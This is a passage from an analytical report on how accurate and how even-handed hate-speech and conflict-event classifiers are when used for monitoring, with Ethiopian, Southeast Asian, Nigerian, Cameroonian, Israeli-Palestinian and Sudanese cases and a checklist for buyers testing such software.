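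The audit's average prevalence of 0.29 per cent is lower than HateDay's 0.7 per cent for the same day of Twitter, most likely because the two used different definitions of hate. HateDay's labellers counted hatred of people for their politics. The audit's labellers followed Twitter's own policy, which covers race, religion, gender and similar traits but not political allegiance. The German figures fit this explanation. HateDay's labellers marked 1.0 per cent of German tweets as hateful, about two thirds of them political, while the audit's figure was 0.25 per cent. HateDay's average also includes four country samples, among them India at 1.7 per cent, while the audit's covers only the language samples. The definition probably matters even more in a civil war, where the rule on insults to an armed group and its supposed ethnic base could by itself change the measured prevalence several times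 over.

The most capable model in either study was OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The team showed it one tweet at a time with a definition of hate speech and asked for a 1 or a 0. It caught a large share of the hate, but only at very low precision. The prompt may partly explain this, because it told the model to count "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group as hate, whereas the human labellers were looking for direct attacks and incitement. The model also never saw the conversation around a tweet. A newer model that uses the labellers' own rules and can read the whole thread may well do better.

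The older, specialised classifiers were also useful for ranking tweets. Perspective had the best average precision among them in every language, and about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2 per cent of its ranking.

At the average prevalence, 100,000 tweets contain about 290 hateful ones. A person who reads the 3,200 tweets with the highest scores will find roughly 145 of them, or one for every 22 tweets read, compared with one in every 345 when reading at random. Reading those 3,200 tweets takes 32 hours at 100 tweets an hour, the speed the audit assumes for moderators. These figures are a strong argument for using the software to select tweets for review and having people decide which ones are hateful.

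The other half of the hate goes undetected, however, and finding it takes a lot of human review. In HateDay, reviewers would have had to read at least a tenth of all tweets to catch more than 80 per cent of the hate, and in Turkish, reading a tenth would have caught only about 40 per cent. Arabic would also need at least ten times as many moderators as German for a similar result.

Platforms can save effort by prioritising widely shared posts. In the audit, two thirds of hateful tweets got no response in their first ten minutes, and 11 per cent of all hateful tweets drew 80 per cent of the engagement. Prioritising by reach makes sense for a company that wants fewer people to see hate, but it is riskier for early warning, because a call to attack one village may only need to reach a few dozen people.

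Tonneau and colleagues also checked Twitter's own moderation and found that about 80 per cent of the hateful tweets were still online five months later. The violent ones were no more likely to have disappeared than the rest. Outside monitors can't count on the platform to remove the worst posts first.

Neither study sampled a war zone. Both cover one day on one platform, mostly in widely spoken languages, and a monitoring team's own collection can be very different. In the random test set from Build Up's Sudanese collection, 7.6 per cent of posts were hateful, because the team had searched for accounts and words connected with the war. The 3.2 per cent figure can't be used for a collection like that, because the top 3.2 per cent of posts could include only about two fifths of the hateful ones, even if the ranking were perfect.

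### Amharic and Afan Oromo

A test much closer to a conflict comes from Ethiopia. Chala (2026), in *From Detection to Counterspeech*, collected public posts from Facebook, X and TikTok in Amharic and Afan Oromo, the country's two most widely spoken languages. The posts date from 2020 to 2025, a period that includes the war in Tigray and the conflicts in the Amhara and Oromia regions. Two people labelled them, and 838 remained after Chala removed those that didn't fit a yes or no decision.

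Chala ran three classifiers on the posts. The strongest used AfroXLMR, a language model built for African languages, with further training on the Amharic part of *AfriHate*. The second, Amharic mBERT, works only in Amharic. The third, Perspective, supports neither language, so Chala gave it human translations into English.

| Classifier | Language of the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
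| AfroXLMR, trained on Amharic posts | Amharic | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| | Afan Oromo | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Amharic mBERT | Amharic | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Perspective, on English translations | Amharic | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| | Afan Oromo | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

Perspective rejected every post in the original languages. On a dashboard, a language the program can't score looks the same as one in which nobody is posting hate. Given careful human translations, it scored 687 of the 838 posts and found 52 of the 502 hateful posts among those 687, about a tenth. One of the Ethiopian fact-checkers and counter-speakers whom Chala interviewed showed how Facebook's automatic translation of an Afan Oromo post had confused who was attacking whom, so a system that relies on machine translation could do worse still.

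The classifier had been trained only on Amharic hate speech, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.29 when it was used on Afan Oromo. The two languages belong to different branches of the same family and use different scripts, so Chala goes a bit too far in reading the fall as a measure of how little data Afan Oromo has. A version trained on labelled Afan Oromo posts might do much better, but nobody tested one here.

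Even the 0.75 is less impressive than it looks. Of the 470 Amharic posts, 331 (70 per cent) were hateful, because Chala chose posts from politically active pages rather than at random. A program that flagged every post would have had a precision of 0.70, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.83, higher than any classifier in the table scored. F1 scores can't be compared between samples with different proportions of hateful posts. Amharic mBERT had an F1 of 0.92 on the kind of data it was trained on but only 0.68 here, even though the high share of hateful posts makes high scores easy to get.

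Chala masked the explicit slurs for ethical reasons, which probably made hateful posts harder to recognise. But the two labellers agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.97, far above the 0.34 of Ayele and colleagues' crowd workers. Chala's posts may have been unusually clear-cut, or the labellers unusually well prepared.

AfroXLMR wrongly flagged 20 harmless Amharic posts, 17 of which were counterspeech, posts that answered or condemned hate speech, often by quoting it. Amharic mBERT wrongly flagged 29, of which 20 were counterspeech. People who write counterspeech in Ethiopia told Chala that platforms make the same mistake with their posts. One, who runs a fact-checking page on TikTok, said the system seems to detect the sensitive words but not the post's purpose. Some now avoid quoting the phrases they want to rebut. With the same fault, a monitoring system could count a surge of posts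 condemning a massacre as a surge of hate speech.

### Why precision falls when hate is rare

A precision of 0.91 would fall if the classifier were run on ordinary posts, as can be shown with simple algebra, so it is not enough reason to act on the classifier's warnings.

Call the prevalence *p*, the recall *r* and the false-positive rate *f*. Out of *N* posts, *p* × *N* are hateful, and the classifier correctly flags *r* × *p* × *N* of them. The other (1 − *p*) × *N* posts are harmless, and it wrongly flags *f* × (1 − *p*) × *N* of those. Precision is the correct flags divided by all the flags, and *N* cancels out:

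precision = (*r* × *p*) / (*r* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

In Chala's Amharic sample, AfroXLMR found 212 of the 331 hateful posts, so *r* is 0.64. It wrongly flagged 20 of the 139 harmless ones, so *f* is 0.144. In the table, both rates stay fixed while the prevalence changes.

| Prevalence | Hateful posts flagged per 10,000 | Harmless posts flagged per 10,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 per cent (Chala's Amharic sample) | 4,511 | 426 | 91 per cent |
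| 10 per cent | 640 | 1,295 | 33 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 64 | 1,424 | 4 per cent |
| 0.29 per cent (the Twitter audit) | 19 | 1,435 | 1 per cent |

The classifier is the same in every row. When 1 per cent of posts are hateful, it still finds 64 of every 100 hateful posts, but it also flags about 22 harmless posts for each hateful one it finds.

The 4 per cent precision is a rough figure because it rests on only 20 wrong flags. Allowing for chance, the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 10 to 21 per cent, which gives a precision between 3 and 6 per cent. A bigger doubt is whether the false-positive rate would be the same on ordinary traffic. Chala's harmless posts came largely from political arguments, and many quoted hate speech, which makes them the hardest kind to classify correctly. Ordinary traffic includes many posts about football, weddings and birthdays, which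 a classifier should rarely mistake for hate. If it wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of such posts, precision at 1 per cent prevalence would be about 39 per cent. The Sudanese classifier wrongly flagged about 4 per cent of harmless posts in its random sample, so a rate well below Chala's is plausible.

A buyer can turn the formula around and ask how low the false-positive rate has to be. With a recall of 0.64 and a prevalence of 1 per cent, half of the flags are right only if the classifier wrongly flags no more than one harmless post in about 155. A seller who quotes a "95 per cent accurate" filter is nowhere near that unless nearly all of the errors are missed posts. (Run backwards, the same arithmetic can correct a monthly total for the classifier's known errors.)

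### What functional tests are good for

A random sample shows how often a classifier is wrong but contains few examples of any one kind of mistake. Functional tests fill that gap with short sentences, each written to check a single skill. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) provides these tests for Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, following an earlier English set, HateCheck.

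The team took 655 sentence patterns with a gap for the name of a group, had native speakers correct machine translations of them, and filled the gaps with groups that face hostility in each country. One Indonesian pattern becomes a threat to keep attacking Muslims until they leave, and a Tagalog one becomes a statement of respect for Muslims. Each language has 22 kinds of test, including threats, slurs, swearing that isn't aimed at anyone, hateful statements with a "not" in them, and sentences that quote hate in order to condemn it. Three native speakers checked each sentence, and the team kept only those on which all three agreed.

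OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, had the highest F1 score in each of the four languages, from 80 to 89 per cent. Most of the smaller free models scored in the 60s and 70s. But training Gemma, a small Google model, on 5,000 labelled Vietnamese posts raised its score from 83 to 89 per cent, just ahead of o3. The same kind of training made several models worse in Indonesian, possibly because their training posts contained too few hateful examples.

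As with Chala's sample, the total scores are hard to interpret because a program that flagged everything would score well. About 68 per cent of the sentences that the team generated are hateful, so such a program would get an F1 of about 81 per cent on the hateful ones. The breakdown by type of test is more useful. Without extra training, the models did well on threats, slurs and hateful swearing. They did worst on sentences that quote or mention hate to condemn it, and also did poorly when a "not" reversed the meaning. Chala found the same weakness with quotation, using different models, different languages and real posts. A buyer should assume that a classifier has this weakness until a test shows otherwise.

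Functional tests can't show how a program will do in use. Keeping only sentences on which everybody agrees removes exactly the posts that people argue about. The sentences also began as English patterns, and the team left out deliberate mixing of languages, which is common in the region and a frequent way of evading moderators. In HateDay the programs averaged 87 per cent on functional tests of this type, and the same programs got 9.4 on real tweets. (The functional tests covered six of the eight languages.)

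### What is known about newer models

Published results for the newest large language models on real hateful posts are hard to find in Burmese, Hausa, Amharic and most other languages spoken in current war zones. The available results are older or measure something else.

*Cross-Lingual Stability and Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Models for Humanitarian NLP* (Nemkova, Adhikari and colleagues, 2025) tested how well six language models could pick out reports of human rights violations. The good results it mentions in Burmese and Lingala, a language of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, are easy to misread because only the instructions were in those languages. The texts were Russian and Ukrainian Telegram messages about the war in Ukraine and news reports in English.

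In the experiment, changing the language of the instructions hardly affected Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, which had an average F1 of 0.80. Mistral 7B, a small free model, averaged 0.56, and its score varied widely with the instruction language. An organisation that wants to run a small model on its own computers should therefore test it with the exact instructions it plans to use. *BURMESE-SAN* (2026), a general set of Burmese tests for language models, could serve as a first check on whether a model can handle Burmese at all.

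The obvious starting point for African languages is *AfriHate*. *AfroXLMR-Social* (2025), which adapts language models to African social media, describes it as posts from X in 15 languages, each labelled as hate, abusive or neutral. According to Chala, the 15 include Amharic and Afan Oromo. The separate label for abuse is useful because confusing abuse with hate was the most common error on Twitter. But *AfriHate* is still a benchmark, and it covers only one platform. Because anyone can download it, newer language models may have been trained on some of its posts and labels, which would inflate their scores.

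Current models may still work in these languages. The best models of 2025 handled much of the Southeast Asian test, and models have improved since. Testing one on a few thousand local posts costs little compared with training a classifier, and it would show whether the model works where the buyer needs it.

### A test that a buyer can demand

Chala found that platforms publish no error rates for Ethiopian languages, and sellers have little reason to volunteer bad ones, so the buyer has to write the test into the contract. Most of what follows comes from the methods used in HateDay and the audit.

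1. Write the definition down first, with rulings on the hard cases. The labellers and the software should both work from this text. If the software is a language model, the definition goes into the prompt word for word.

2. Draw the test posts at random from the stream the system will really read, after its keyword and account filters, and take a separate sample for each language. Use recent posts, and don't show them to the seller. Posts that users have reported are no substitute, because rival groups in Ethiopia report each other's posts as a weapon.

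3. Have three native speakers label every post without seeing what the software decided, and choose people from different regions or communities. The Twitter audit hid four known examples, two of them hateful, in every batch of 2,500 posts, and a labeller who missed any of them had to redo the batch. One experienced person then reread every tweet that at least one labeller had called hateful. It is worth doing the same for posts that the software flagged and all three labellers passed, since tired readers miss things too.

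4. Make the sample big enough to contain hate. With 100 hateful posts, a measured recall of 64 per cent could be off by about 9 points either way. At a prevalence of 1 per cent, that takes 10,000 posts. For violent hate at the level found on Twitter it would take 400,000, which nobody will pay for, so the buyer should split the sample.

Suppose the software flags 2,000 of 100,000 posts. People read 500 of the flagged posts and find 200 hateful, which gives a precision of 40 per cent and implies about 800 hateful posts among all the flags. They also read 5,000 of the 98,000 unflagged posts and find 10 hateful, which implies about 196 missed. Recall is then 800 out of 996, or 80 per cent. Because this estimate depends on those 10 posts, the true figure could be from about 69 to 89 per cent. Three people reading 5,500 posts each at 100 an hour need 165 hours. At the 5 to 24 dollars an hour that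 the audit paid its labellers, this costs about 800 to 4,000 dollars per language.

5. Ask for counts as well as percentages: correct flags, wrong flags, missed posts, and posts the software couldn't score at all. The buyer should get these for each language, at the cut-off the system will use, with the wrong flags on counterspeech listed separately. If people are going to read the highest-scored posts, the buyer also needs to know how much of the hate is in the top 1, 3 and 10 per cent.

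6. Run some cheap alternatives on the same posts. These should include a program that flags everything, the team's existing word list, a free classifier and a current large language model with the written definition. If the product can't clearly beat them, there's no reason to buy it.

7. Add a couple of hundred functional sentences from local speakers. For every attack there should be a harmless sentence with the same words, one that quotes the attack to condemn it, and one that negates it.

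8. Set the pass mark before anyone sees the results, and base it on the people who will read the flags. A team that can check 200 posts a day and needs to find at least 10 real cases among them can live with a precision of 5 per cent. A system that sends alerts without a human check needs a far higher one.

9. Repeat the test with a fresh sample every few months, and whenever the seller changes the model or somebody rewrites the prompt. Perspective's developers update it periodically, and a service that passed in the spring may be a different program by the autumn.

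## Errors that fall more heavily on one side

A classifier that makes many mistakes can still show which side in a war is posting more hate speech, as long as it makes mistakes equally often for both sides. If it handles one side's language better, it reports that side's hate speech and misses much of the other's.

Suppose supporters of an army and supporters of a rebel movement each write 500 hateful posts in a month. The army's supporters write in the national language, and the classifier finds 80 per cent of their hateful posts. The rebels' supporters write in a regional language, and it finds 30 per cent of theirs. The dashboard shows 400 hateful posts from one side and 150 from the other. A mission relying on it might send its patrols to protect the rebels' villages and leave villages on the army's side exposed. This classifier finds 55 per cent of all the hateful posts. A second classifier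 that found 40 per cent on each side would miss more posts, but it would show 200 from each side, correctly reflecting that both wrote the same number.

Wrongly flagged posts can distort the picture in the other direction. If the first classifier also flags 1 per cent of the harmless posts in the national language and 6 per cent in the regional one, it adds 95 flags to one side and 570 to the other, bringing the totals to 495 and 720. The rebels now look worse, although the classifier still misses most of their actual hate speech. Chala found a recall gap this wide between Amharic and Afan Oromo.

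### Battles and attacks on civilians in Nigeria and Cameroon

Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, tested whether language models make different mistakes about state forces and other armed groups. They used reports of violence rather than hate speech, taken from ACLED (Armed Conflict Location and Event Data), a widely used human-coded record of political violence and protest. The models had to sort each short description into one of ACLED's six categories: battles, violence against civilians, explosions, protests, riots, and strategic developments such as arrests or curfews. The test used 1,000 events from each country, from 2020 to 2024, with state and non-state actors equally represented.

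Gemma, Llama, Mistral and OLMo were general models that anyone can download. Muki and Owolabi trained two more models on 81,104 African events from ACLED. AfroConfliBERT is a BERT-type classifier, and AfroConfliLLAMA is the same Llama model fine-tuned with LoRA.

Gemma labelled 62 of Cameroon's 339 battles (18.29 per cent) as violence against civilians, and Llama labelled 35 that way. The two trained models made this mistake three times between them. Gemma never labelled violence against civilians as a battle. Muki and Owolabi call these battles legitimate because the law of war lets fighters attack each other, though an ACLED label doesn't show that anyone fought lawfully.

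Such errors inflate the number of attacks on civilians, but they don't necessarily favour either party. Checking whether they do requires splitting them by actor, as in the next table for the "violence against civilians" label in Nigeria. Each gap is the rate for state forces minus the rate for non-state groups, in percentage points. A negative recall gap means that the model missed a larger share of the attacks by state forces. A negative false-positive gap means that it wrongly applied the label to non-state groups more often.

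| Model | Accuracy over all six categories (per cent) | Recall gap | False-positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 65.4 | −1.2 | +2.6 |
| OLMo | 76.0 | −12.5 | −7.3 |
| Llama | 78.5 | 0.0 | −17.7 |
| Mistral | 79.3 | −22.5 | −5.3 |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | 97.0 | −6.6 | −0.8 |
| AfroConfliBERT | 97.2 | −4.0 | −0.6 |

Gaps of more than 5 points are too large to attribute to chance, but the smaller ones may well be chance. Mistral was the most accurate of the general models and had the widest recall gap. In Cameroon, where it was also the most accurate of the four, it wrongly applied the label to non-state groups 14.5 points more often than to state forces. Gemma was the least accurate in both countries and had no clear gap in either. Someone who chose the most accurate general model would have picked the one that missed the most violence by the army and police relative to violence by others.

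Training on conflict data removed most of this imbalance. In Nigeria, AfroConfliLLAMA still missed a larger share of attacks by state forces than of attacks by other groups. AfroConfliBERT erred the other way in Cameroon, where its rate of wrongly labelling events as attacks on civilians was 8.4 percentage points higher for state forces than for other groups. Putting worked examples in the prompt was less dependable. With five examples, Llama's two kinds of error in Cameroon balanced almost exactly, but the share of battles that OLMo mislabelled as attacks on civilians rose from 4 to 11 per cent.

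The study's abstract also reports that models in Nigeria legitimised state actors 36.5 per cent more often than non-state actors "in identical tactical contexts". This is easy to misread, because the measure behind it, statistical parity difference, does not match events by context or take account of what ACLED recorded. It is the share of state-actor events that a model labels as violence against civilians, minus the same share for non-state actors. Llama's figure was −36.4 percentage points. If the army attacked civilians in a smaller share of its events than Boko Haram did, even a model that labelled every event correctly would show a gap.

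Both trained models agreed with ACLED on about 97 per cent of the Nigerian events but still had gaps of about 31 points, so most of Llama's 36-point gap must already be in ACLED's labels. This measure therefore doesn't show that training left a large bias in place. The smaller gaps in recall and false positives are better evidence of what remained. ACLED's record could also be slanted, for instance if local reporters depend on army statements. A model trained to reproduce ACLED's labels would then inherit the slant, and a test against those labels would not detect it.

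### When a phrase changes the label

Muki and Owolabi also took events that their scoring rated as clear-cut, edited the descriptions, and counted how often a model's label flipped. For comparison, they made edits that shouldn't matter, such as replacing "Monday" with "Tuesday" or "two" with "three".

In Cameroon, adding "violating human rights" changed 66.7 per cent of the labels, against 12.2 per cent for the neutral edits. The 66.7 per cent is four of six cases pooled across six models, so it probably comes from a single event, and the true rate could be anywhere from 22 to 96 per cent. A human coder who read that soldiers had violated human rights might also reasonably change the label.

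The Nigerian results are more reliable, with 114 cases for each phrase. Adding "unprovoked" flipped 21.1 per cent of the labels and "using excessive force" flipped 19.3 per cent, while the neutral edits flipped 4.4 per cent. Neither phrase had a clear effect in Cameroon. OLMo was the most sensitive to such condemning phrases, which flipped 34.2 per cent of its Nigerian labels. No type of edit flipped any of AfroConfliBERT's labels in Cameroon, or more than 7.9 per cent of them in Nigeria. In a war this sensitivity can easily become one-sided, because each party describes the other's attacks as unprovoked and its own as operations.

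Asking the model to explain its answer rarely exposes the problem. When Mistral's label flipped, its explanation also changed 81 per cent of the time, but the explanation mentioned the inserted words as the reason in only 8 per cent of flips.

Two things limit how far these results generalise. The trained models learned from ACLED's tidy English summaries, and the test used more of them. In 8 of the 20 events that Muki and Owolabi examined closely, the item that most influenced AfroConfliBERT's decision was a punctuation mark, so the model had probably learned something about ACLED's formatting as well as about violence. It might be less stable on a Facebook post in Pidgin. The general models had only 3 to 7 billion parameters, the adjustable weights inside a model. Muki and Owolabi chose them because they are cheap to run, and a small organisation might choose them for the same reason, but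 their scores are weak evidence about how much larger models would perform.

### Arabic and Hebrew on Meta's platforms

The closest parallel on social media is Meta's content moderation during the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, had asked for an independent study of whether the company moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias. Meta commissioned the consultancy BSR, which produced *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta’s Impacts in Israel and Palestine* (Allison-Hope, Vaughan and Andersen, 2022).

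BSR found that Meta made both kinds of error in both languages, but wrongly removed more Arabic content per user and missed more violations in Hebrew. Meta's software also detected possible violations in Arabic at a much higher rate, partly because Meta had a hostile speech classifier for Arabic and none for Hebrew. Meta had also lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the weeks before the fighting, and on peak days the number of cases rose to as much as ten times the usual level.

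The Arabic classifier was probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects, because the dialect is less common and the classifier had learned from the decisions of human reviewers who did not always understand it. Keyword lists also caused errors. A worker at an outsourcing provider added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags, working from a US Treasury list that named the Al Aqsa Brigade. This hid the hashtag from search results while people were using it to refer to the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam.

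BSR found no evidence of intentional bias and described the unequal effect on Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users as unintentional. It published no error rates. It also had no figures for how much content in each language actually broke the rules, so it couldn't tell whether the system made more errors in one language or people using that language broke the rules more often. The review is good evidence of the errors' causes and direction, but not of their size.

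Meta had launched a Hebrew hostile speech classifier by September 2022. Meta (2023) marked BSR's recommendation on the classifier as complete and promised software that would recognise Arabic dialects. By June 2024, according to Meta (2024), the company had implemented 10 of BSR's 21 recommendations and was still working on five. The unfinished ones included sending Arabic posts to reviewers who know the dialect and tracking hate speech by the group it attacks. Without that tracking, Meta can't tell whether its software catches antisemitic and anti-Palestinian posts equally well.

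The Gaza war tested Meta's repairs. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Meta lowered how certain its software had to be that a comment broke the rules before acting on it. Ynet's *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* reports that Meta cut the threshold from the usual 80 per cent to 40 per cent across the region, and then to 25 per cent for Palestinians alone, because hateful comments kept coming from the Palestinian territories. *Inside Meta, Debate Over What’s Fair in Suppressing Comments in the Palestinian Territories* (Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell, 2023) adds that the tools struggled with Palestinian Arabic and in some cases had too little Hebrew data. The Middle East Institute notes that soon after the attack, Meta admitted internally that it wasn't using its new Hebrew classifier on Instagram comments because it lacked data.

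If the scores are accurate probabilities, three out of four comments scored at 25 per cent are harmless. A lower cut-off isn't unfair in itself, because a classifier that scores hateful comments in Palestinian Arabic too low would need one to reach the same recall. But judging whether that is the case requires measured error rates, which Meta has not published. When the Office of Elizabeth Warren (2024), a US senator, asked for removals by language, Meta gave a single total for Hebrew and Arabic of more than 2.2 million items removed or marked as disturbing in nine days.

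Outsiders have had to rely on indirect evidence. The BBC's *How Facebook restricted news in Palestinian territories* compared engagement (comments, reactions and shares) on news organisations' Facebook pages in the year before and the year after the attack. Engagement fell by 77 per cent for 20 Palestinian outlets and rose by nearly 37 per cent for 20 Israeli ones. It nearly doubled for 30 Arabic-language outlets based elsewhere, so trouble with Arabic in general can't explain the fall. Still, engagement depends on much besides moderation, and Meta said pages posting only about the war were more likely to be affected. Meta confirmed to the BBC that it had toughened moderation of Palestinian comments on Instagram and said it had since reversed the change, without giving a date.

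Campaigners' case files have the opposite weakness, because they leave out the posts that were handled correctly. The Express Tribune's *Report accuses Meta of systematically suppressing Palestinian content* (2026) covers a collection of 3,520 cases. The collection shows that people keep complaining of wrongful restrictions, but it can't be used to calculate Meta's error rate.

In January 2025 Meta began relying less on its own searches for hateful content and more on user reports, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*. The new approach may well also be unequal, because the better-organised side can file more reports.

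Uneven moderation on Facebook or Instagram skews the results of an agency monitoring from outside in the opposite direction. As with the RSF's missing Facebook posts in Sudan, the side that the platform moderates less will look more hateful, even to a classifier that treats both sides equally.

### How to look for one-sided error

The basic check is to calculate recall and the false-positive rate separately for each language, dialect and side, rather than relying on a single average. For hate speech, splitting the results by target as well as by author also helps. A Sudanese classifier might catch most hatred of the Rizeigat but little hatred of people from the north, even when all the posts are in the same variety of Arabic.

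Comparing recall between the two sides takes a bigger test set than an overall score does. With 100 hateful posts from each side, the measured difference in recall is uncertain by about 14 points either way, so the test would usually detect a gap as large as Mistral's 22.5 points but often miss one of 10. Detecting a 10-point gap reliably takes about 400 hateful posts from each side. A team that can't label that many should at least report the uncertainty with the comparison.

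Swapping names takes less work. The tester takes a sentence such as "Soldiers shot three farmers near the market", replaces "soldiers" with "separatists", and runs both versions. Both should get the same ACLED category. For hate speech, the tester swaps the name of the group under attack. Suppose the label differs in 40 of 200 pairs. If 20 pairs get the label only when the sentence names the army and 20 only when it names the rebels, the classifier is inconsistent but doesn't favor either side. If the split is 35 to 5, it treats the two sides differently. Neutral edits like Muki and Owolabi's show how many labels change for no good reason. Their name substitutions don't show whether the errors favor one side, because all the replacement names listed in their Nigerian results, such as "security forces" and "government troops", refer to the state's side.

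Swapping group names in a test sentence can't show whether a system handles one dialect worse than another, because the rest of the sentence stays in the same dialect. Testing for that requires native speakers to write the same set of sentences in each dialect. A swap can also change the meaning enough to justify a different label. For example, a threat against a small minority can be more alarming than the same words about a national army. Testers should leave out pairs whose two versions local readers would label differently.

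Monitors have to choose which error measures to equalise, because no imperfect classifier can have the same recall, false-positive rate and precision (the share of flags that are correct) on both sides when the sides post hate at different rates. Suppose 10 per cent of one side's posts and 1 per cent of the other's are hateful, and the classifier has a recall of 80 per cent and a false-positive rate of 2 per cent for both. Its flags are correct 82 per cent of the time on the first side and 29 per cent on the second. For comparing the two sides' hostility, recall and the false-positive rate should be equal. If a flag leads to a penalty for the post's author, precision matters more, because most of the people flagged on the less hateful side would be innocent.

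### When the two sides dispute the label

All these checks compare the software's output with labels that people assigned, and in a war the labels themselves are disputed. A classifier could therefore have the same error rates for both sides and still enforce a rule that one of them considers unjust.

In 2021, Meta's rules on dangerous organisations fell more heavily on Palestinians. The rules followed US terrorist designations, which focus disproportionately on groups that identify as Muslim, and made no exception for praising a listed group in its role as a government. Because Hamas governed Gaza, Palestinians were more likely to break the rules, and BSR counted this as a source of unequal treatment even where Meta applied them correctly. In January 2024, Meta replaced the ban on "praise" with a narrower one on "glorification". That change could have altered the number of Palestinian violations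 without changing the software's measured error rate.

Single phrases cause the same trouble. In *Posts That Include "From the River to the Sea"* (2024), the Oversight Board ruled that three posts containing that slogan did not break Meta's rules on hate speech, incitement or dangerous organisations. Many people hear the slogan as a call to destroy Israel and many others hear it as a call for Palestinian freedom, and a larger test sample won't settle which reading is right.

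Even ACLED's more factual categories are open to dispute. Muki and Owolabi call the choice between battles and violence against civilians the most contested decision in the data, because the coder has to judge whether an armed group is organised and whether it meant to attack civilians. In one Nigerian event, gunmen killed a judge's police orderly and abducted the judge and the driver. ACLED coded this as a battle, but five of the six models labelled it violence against civilians, as many human readers would.

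The objection limits what equal error rates can prove, but the checks are still useful for the many posts whose meaning nobody disputes. A call to burn down a village is hateful whoever writes it, and a classifier that catches such calls in Hebrew but misses them in Arabic, or the reverse, is faulty under any labelling rules. For disputed posts, the monitoring team can recruit labellers from each side, keep their labels apart and score the classifier against both sets. Build Up's Sudanese labellers concluded that nobody in their position could label without bias, so keeping two sets of labels is more honest than forcing a consensus. If the software agrees with one community's labels far more often than with the other's, it is reproducing that community's judgement. The dashboard can then count the posts that both groups call hateful and show the disputed ones separately, with the number for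 each side.

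## Turning flagged posts into a trend

The line on a monitoring dashboard plots an index, either the number of flagged posts in each period or their share of all posts collected. People tend to read it as a direct measure of hatred.

The number of hateful posts and their share of all posts can move in opposite directions. If a battle doubles the total number of posts and hateful posts rise by half, the count is up 50 per cent and the share is down 25 per cent. The count shows how much abuse is in circulation, and the share shows whether the conversation as a whole has turned nastier.

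A daily index also varies by chance. In October 2025 Build Up's software flagged about 123 posts a day on Sudan as hate speech. At that volume, chance alone can make two ordinary days differ by 25 per cent, or take a state with a twentieth of the flags from six to twelve overnight. Calls for violence came to only about 39 a day. Posts also arrive in bursts as people copy each other, so the actual variation is larger than chance alone would produce.

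### Ten months of figures from Sudan

Build Up's monthly Sudan reports are a useful case because the organisation publishes its figures and tries to explain them. *Sudan Monthly Social Media Report October 2025* (2025) has the fullest set. It counts 3,826 hate speech posts, or 4.91 per cent of the total, which implies about 78,000 posts in all. The Youth Citizens Observers Network analysed about 22,000 posts from the same month and the same three platforms, allAfrica reported. The total depends on who collects the posts and how, so nobody can safely compare one team's share of hate speech with another's.

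The totals in the table come from the same kind of division, which is possible only for October and May because Build Up published too little data for the other months.

| Month | Published hate speech figure | Total posts | Collection notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 3,826 posts, 4.91 per cent | about 78,000 | Facebook, X and TikTok |
| November | 6.6 per cent | unknown | Hate speech figures for Facebook only |
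| December to January | posts down about 17 per cent | unknown | All three platforms |
| February 2026 | posts down 22.8 per cent | unknown | Large RSF pages closed in January and February |
| March | posts up 27.71 per cent | unknown | Same collection methods as February |
| April | 6.21 per cent | unknown | Same as March |
| May | 11.75 per cent | about 84,000 | Same as April |
| June | 9.67 per cent | unknown | Same as May |
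| July | 12.15 per cent | unknown | Same as June |

### Why the line moves when hatred doesn't

The simplest cause of a change in the count is a change in the number of posts collected. If December's hate speech count is set at 100, January's was 83, February's 64 and March's 82. Build Up's *Sudan Social Media Listening monthly report (December 2025 – January 2026)* (2026) links January's fall to fading discussion of El Fasher, the Darfur city the RSF captured in October. Build Up's *Sudan Monthly Social Media Report March 2026* (2026) links March's rise to events such as the army's recapture of the town of Bara and RSF drone attacks.

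Those explanations may be right, but posts calling for peace followed the same path, falling 35 per cent in February and rising 32.45 per cent in March. Both counts would move this way if the total number of posts collected fell and then rose. In February, the number of hate posts per peace post rose by almost a fifth, although the hate count dropped. Peace posts are a poor substitute for the missing total, since their number also depends on events. Still, Build Up's *Sudan Monthly Social Media Report April 2026* (2026) mentions a decline in the share of hate speech over "the past two months". If that includes March, the share fell in a month when the count rose by more than a quarter.

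The platforms monitored can also change from month to month. Build Up's *Sudan Monthly Social Media Report November 2025* (2025) compares the rate of hate speech on Facebook alone, 6.6 per cent, with October's 4.91 per cent across three platforms, and calls the difference an increase of about 30 per cent. If hate speech was already more common on Facebook than on the other two platforms in October, there may have been no increase. The reported 48 per cent drop in peace messages has the same problem, because it compares 539 Facebook posts with 1,032 posts from three platforms. If Facebook carried about half of October's peace posts, the number on Facebook barely changed, yet Build Up attributed the drop to a lack of resources for producing peace content. One November comparison is more reliable. Hate posts on Facebook alone drew 2.06 million likes, more than the 1.8 million on all three platforms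 in October, so including the other two platforms in November could only have made the rise larger.

Account closures shrink the collection too. Build Up's *Sudan Monthly Social Media Report February 2026* (2026) lists Ahmed Kabori's page among the RSF-aligned pages that closed early in the year. When a page closes, the count drops at once, whatever its followers say elsewhere. A team that collects old months later will also miss posts that have since disappeared, so those months will seem to have had less hate speech than they did.

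Build Up's instructions for Phoenix, the collecting tool, explain that a Facebook keyword search returns the most recent posts, up to a maximum the user sets, and can't be restricted to particular dates. If the maximum is 5,000, those posts might reach back three weeks in a quiet month but only two days after a massacre. The count is 5,000 both times, and the "monthly" figure covers only the days just before the search. Collections also sometimes time out and leave gaps. Build Up leaves its keyword lists, account lists and limits out of the monthly reports, though partners can ask for the underlying data.

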